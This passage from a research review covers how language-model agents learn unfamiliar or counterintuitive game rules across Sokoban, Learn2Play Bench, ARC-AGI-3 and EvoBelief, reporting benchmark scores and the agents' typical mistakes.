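The evidence for a general collapse is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The chance of success in eight attempts fell for all four models on Frozen Lake, but on Sokoban it clearly fell for only one and rose for two. Most of the models could hardly solve any Sudoku puzzles before or after ordinary RL.

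A learner with only one life gets only one attempt, so it benefits from the small gain from RL and the loss of variety does it no immediate harm. The harm comes later, because a model that keeps repeating one approach stops discovering better ones. In this example, the model was left with a policy that failed nearly four times out of five.

The method in the last row of the table, called SPA, has the model explore before it learns to seek reward. The model first plays freely, describing the current position and predicting the next one before each move. SPA then replaces the model's descriptions and predictions with the correct ones and trains the model on the corrected records. It also adds the coordinates of important objects to each position, which makes the game easier to understand. After this training, the model goes through ordinary RL.

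In Sokoban, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 59.8% of single attempts after this training, compared with 25.6% after ordinary RL. Adding coordinates without the prediction training gave 52.7%, so much of the improvement came from describing the board more clearly. On Frozen Lake, coordinates alone gave 27.6%, and most of the improvement came from learning to predict what happens next. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding correct predictions during RL, which helped less than teaching the model to predict beforehand.

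SPA needs an environment where free exploration is harmless. The model learns what a hole in the ice does from records of its own play, which may include falling into one. A fall in a simulator does almost no harm. A robot would have to get such records from a simulator or from other robots' accidents.

### Games with counterintuitive rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 text games in which common sense can mislead players. In one, players earn a promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. Players have to work out the rules from the results of their actions. They get five attempts at most games and ten at each of the five hardest. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts, but the underlying rule stays the same.

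The researchers tested 11 models in the same agent software and recruited college students to play the same games, with 21 to 30 players in each. They scaled the scores so that they could average them across games:

| | Best attempt | Average of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best human player of each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Average of the five best human players | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
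| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people scored higher than the agents. But they selected these people for their high scores from more than 20 players per game, and Claude Opus 5.5 still did better on average across attempts. Claude Opus 5 scored 81.8 on its best attempts when it used Anthropic's own agent software. The strongest models can evidently learn rules that contradict common sense, while weaker ones struggle much more. Because any new game takes time to learn, the results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from misleading expectations.

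Some of the agents' mistakes came from beliefs that they formed during play and that resemble a dogmatic prior. In one run of a game about combining ingredients to make gems, Claude Opus 5 concluded after several failures that more valuable gems were impossible and kept repeating the recipes it knew. In another run, it used EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt. A single failed combination led to an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. The agent then had no reason to collect the evidence that would have proved the instruction wrong.

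People varied their play more than agents did. In the games that stayed the same, the similarity between one attempt and the next averaged 0.54 for the three best human players and 0.66 for agents. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, and agents did 22% of the time. Variety helps in these games because a failed experiment loses only part of one attempt's score.

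One possible remedy is for the agent to keep a full record of what happened, not just its conclusions. It can then go back to the evidence when a conclusion turns out to be wrong, though it won't necessarily do so. With the model Kimi K3, this simple method had the highest average best score (63.3) of six ways of carrying over experience, with EvoTest close behind (62.4). With Claude Opus 5, EvoTest scored higher than the full record (66.1 versus 60.9).

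Agents could also learn the wrong lesson from success. Some remembered the position of a menu item that had worked and chose that position again after the menu had changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast when the characters and layouts changed between attempts as when they stayed the same, while Claude Opus 5 improved almost as fast with the changes as without them. In one run, Opus 5 worked out a general rule about what its fictional bosses wanted and applied it to new bosses without testing each one.

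### Games that need only core knowledge

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games designed to require almost no learned knowledge. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), players need only the kinds of core knowledge that psychologists attribute to infants, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and colours don't have their usual meanings, such as green for "go". Players receive no instructions and have to discover the goal themselves.

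The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it the first time they encountered it. The players were adults, so they may have used years of experience with puzzles and screens as well as core knowledge.

The scoring rewards players for needing few actions. For each level that an agent completes, the score is roughly

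(human number of actions / agent's number of actions)²

so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a typical successful person gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the easy first level contributes only a fifteenth of the total, and an agent that took five times as many actions as a person on that level and then got stuck would score about 0.3%.

The leading models scored about that much when the benchmark was released in March 2026, and near-perfect scores followed within months. The table shows results on the private games used for the official comparison. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other set-up, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

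| Model | Date | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could solve the games.

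The scores in March therefore don't show that pretrained models can't handle environments that call only for core knowledge. It is less clear why the models improved so quickly. The games in the table are private, so models should not have seen them, but developers may have trained newer models on many similar puzzles, which would make the games less unfamiliar than their designers intended.

### What went wrong in the early games

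Low-scoring games are still useful for understanding how expectations mislead, because each game leaves a record of the agent's actions and often of its reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 such records from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Other AI models did much of the initial analysis, and people checked the findings.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but not why it mattered. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth step that one action turned a container, and by its sixth that another made the container pour or dip paint. It never combined these facts into a plan for painting the target pattern.

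The models also mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in those games. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks. The designers had removed familiar objects so that players couldn't rely on learned knowledge, but the models still applied it when they saw a slight resemblance.

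Success sometimes strengthened a mistake. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 actions on the wrong assumption that a click teleported its character, because the level was easy enough to win that way. The next level required the real rule, which involved matching and pushing shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets until it ran out of moves. An agent that survives a danger by luck could become overconfident in the same way.

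Agents that seemed stubborn may sometimes have lost the evidence they needed to revise their expectations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving the model's reasoning between moves and condensing long histories tripled GPT-5.6's scores. In the painting game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with these settings. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort without the adapter.

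The software around a model can affect performance as much as the model itself. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30% to 100% when the model was part of a larger agent system. This makes it harder to tell what a pretrained model expects or ignores, because the same model may correct a mistake in one set-up and repeat it in another.

None of these scores measures safety directly. The foundation argues that an agent faces fewer hazards if it needs fewer actions. This is true if the risk per action stays the same, but an agent could also finish quickly by taking more risks. Some of the games include an "undo" action, and at least one gives the player three lives, so an agent can test a theory by losing and then try again.

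### Testing rules before relying on them

EvoBelief succeeded in the grid with the hidden rules because it treated each expectation as something to test. When a prediction fails, the system records a possible rule of the form "under this condition, this action leads to this result". It may keep several rival explanations at first. For example, a compound might have decomposed because of the temperature, the heating time or the container. The system then looks for evidence in later events, or runs an experiment if the answer would change its next action.

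A rule can guide the agent only after it has worked in at least two episodes and with at least two sets of objects. The event that first suggested the rule doesn't count as support. If the rule later fails, the system narrows it to the conditions where it still holds, or stops using it.

In ALFWorld, an agent relying on its pretrained expectations tried to cool a mug with a fridge on the other side of the kitchen. Nothing happened, and the agent used up its 50 decisions without recovering. EvoBelief had already learned a rule from earlier attempts with bread and lettuce: it must be standing at the open fridge to cool something. It went there first and finished the task in ten decisions. Over 134 tasks, EvoBelief succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 43% for the agent without learned rules.

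Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. In the grid tasks, the full system succeeded in 79% of episodes. Without experiments, its success rate fell to 0.4%, because the agent rarely did the unexpected things that would have revealed the rules. Requiring the agent to confirm a rule before using it made almost no difference. In a separate set of episodes, it succeeded 70% of the time with this requirement and 68% without it. The researchers point out that actions in these games always have the same result under the same conditions, so one observation is often enough. Confirmation should matter more where results are partly random, but these experiments don't show this.

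The system was also slow to abandon a rule that was no longer true. In one series of episodes, the blue key's rule failed in episodes 21 and 22 before the agent gave it up. The agent succeeded again in episode 24 and confirmed the rule for the green key in episode 26. Two failures do little harm in a grid that resets itself. If each had carried a 10% chance of destroying the agent, the two together would have had a 19% chance of ending its learning.

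The experiments are themselves risky because their results are unknown. In the grid tasks, EvoBelief took about four experimental steps per episode. Wang and colleagues suggest that, where experiments might be costly or irreversible, agents should run them only within explicit risk limits or with a person's approval. SOOPER's switching rule is one way to set such a limit. Such limits would probably not have saved the compound in the first example, because the agent was confident that 100 °C was safe and had no reason to treat heating the compound as an experiment.
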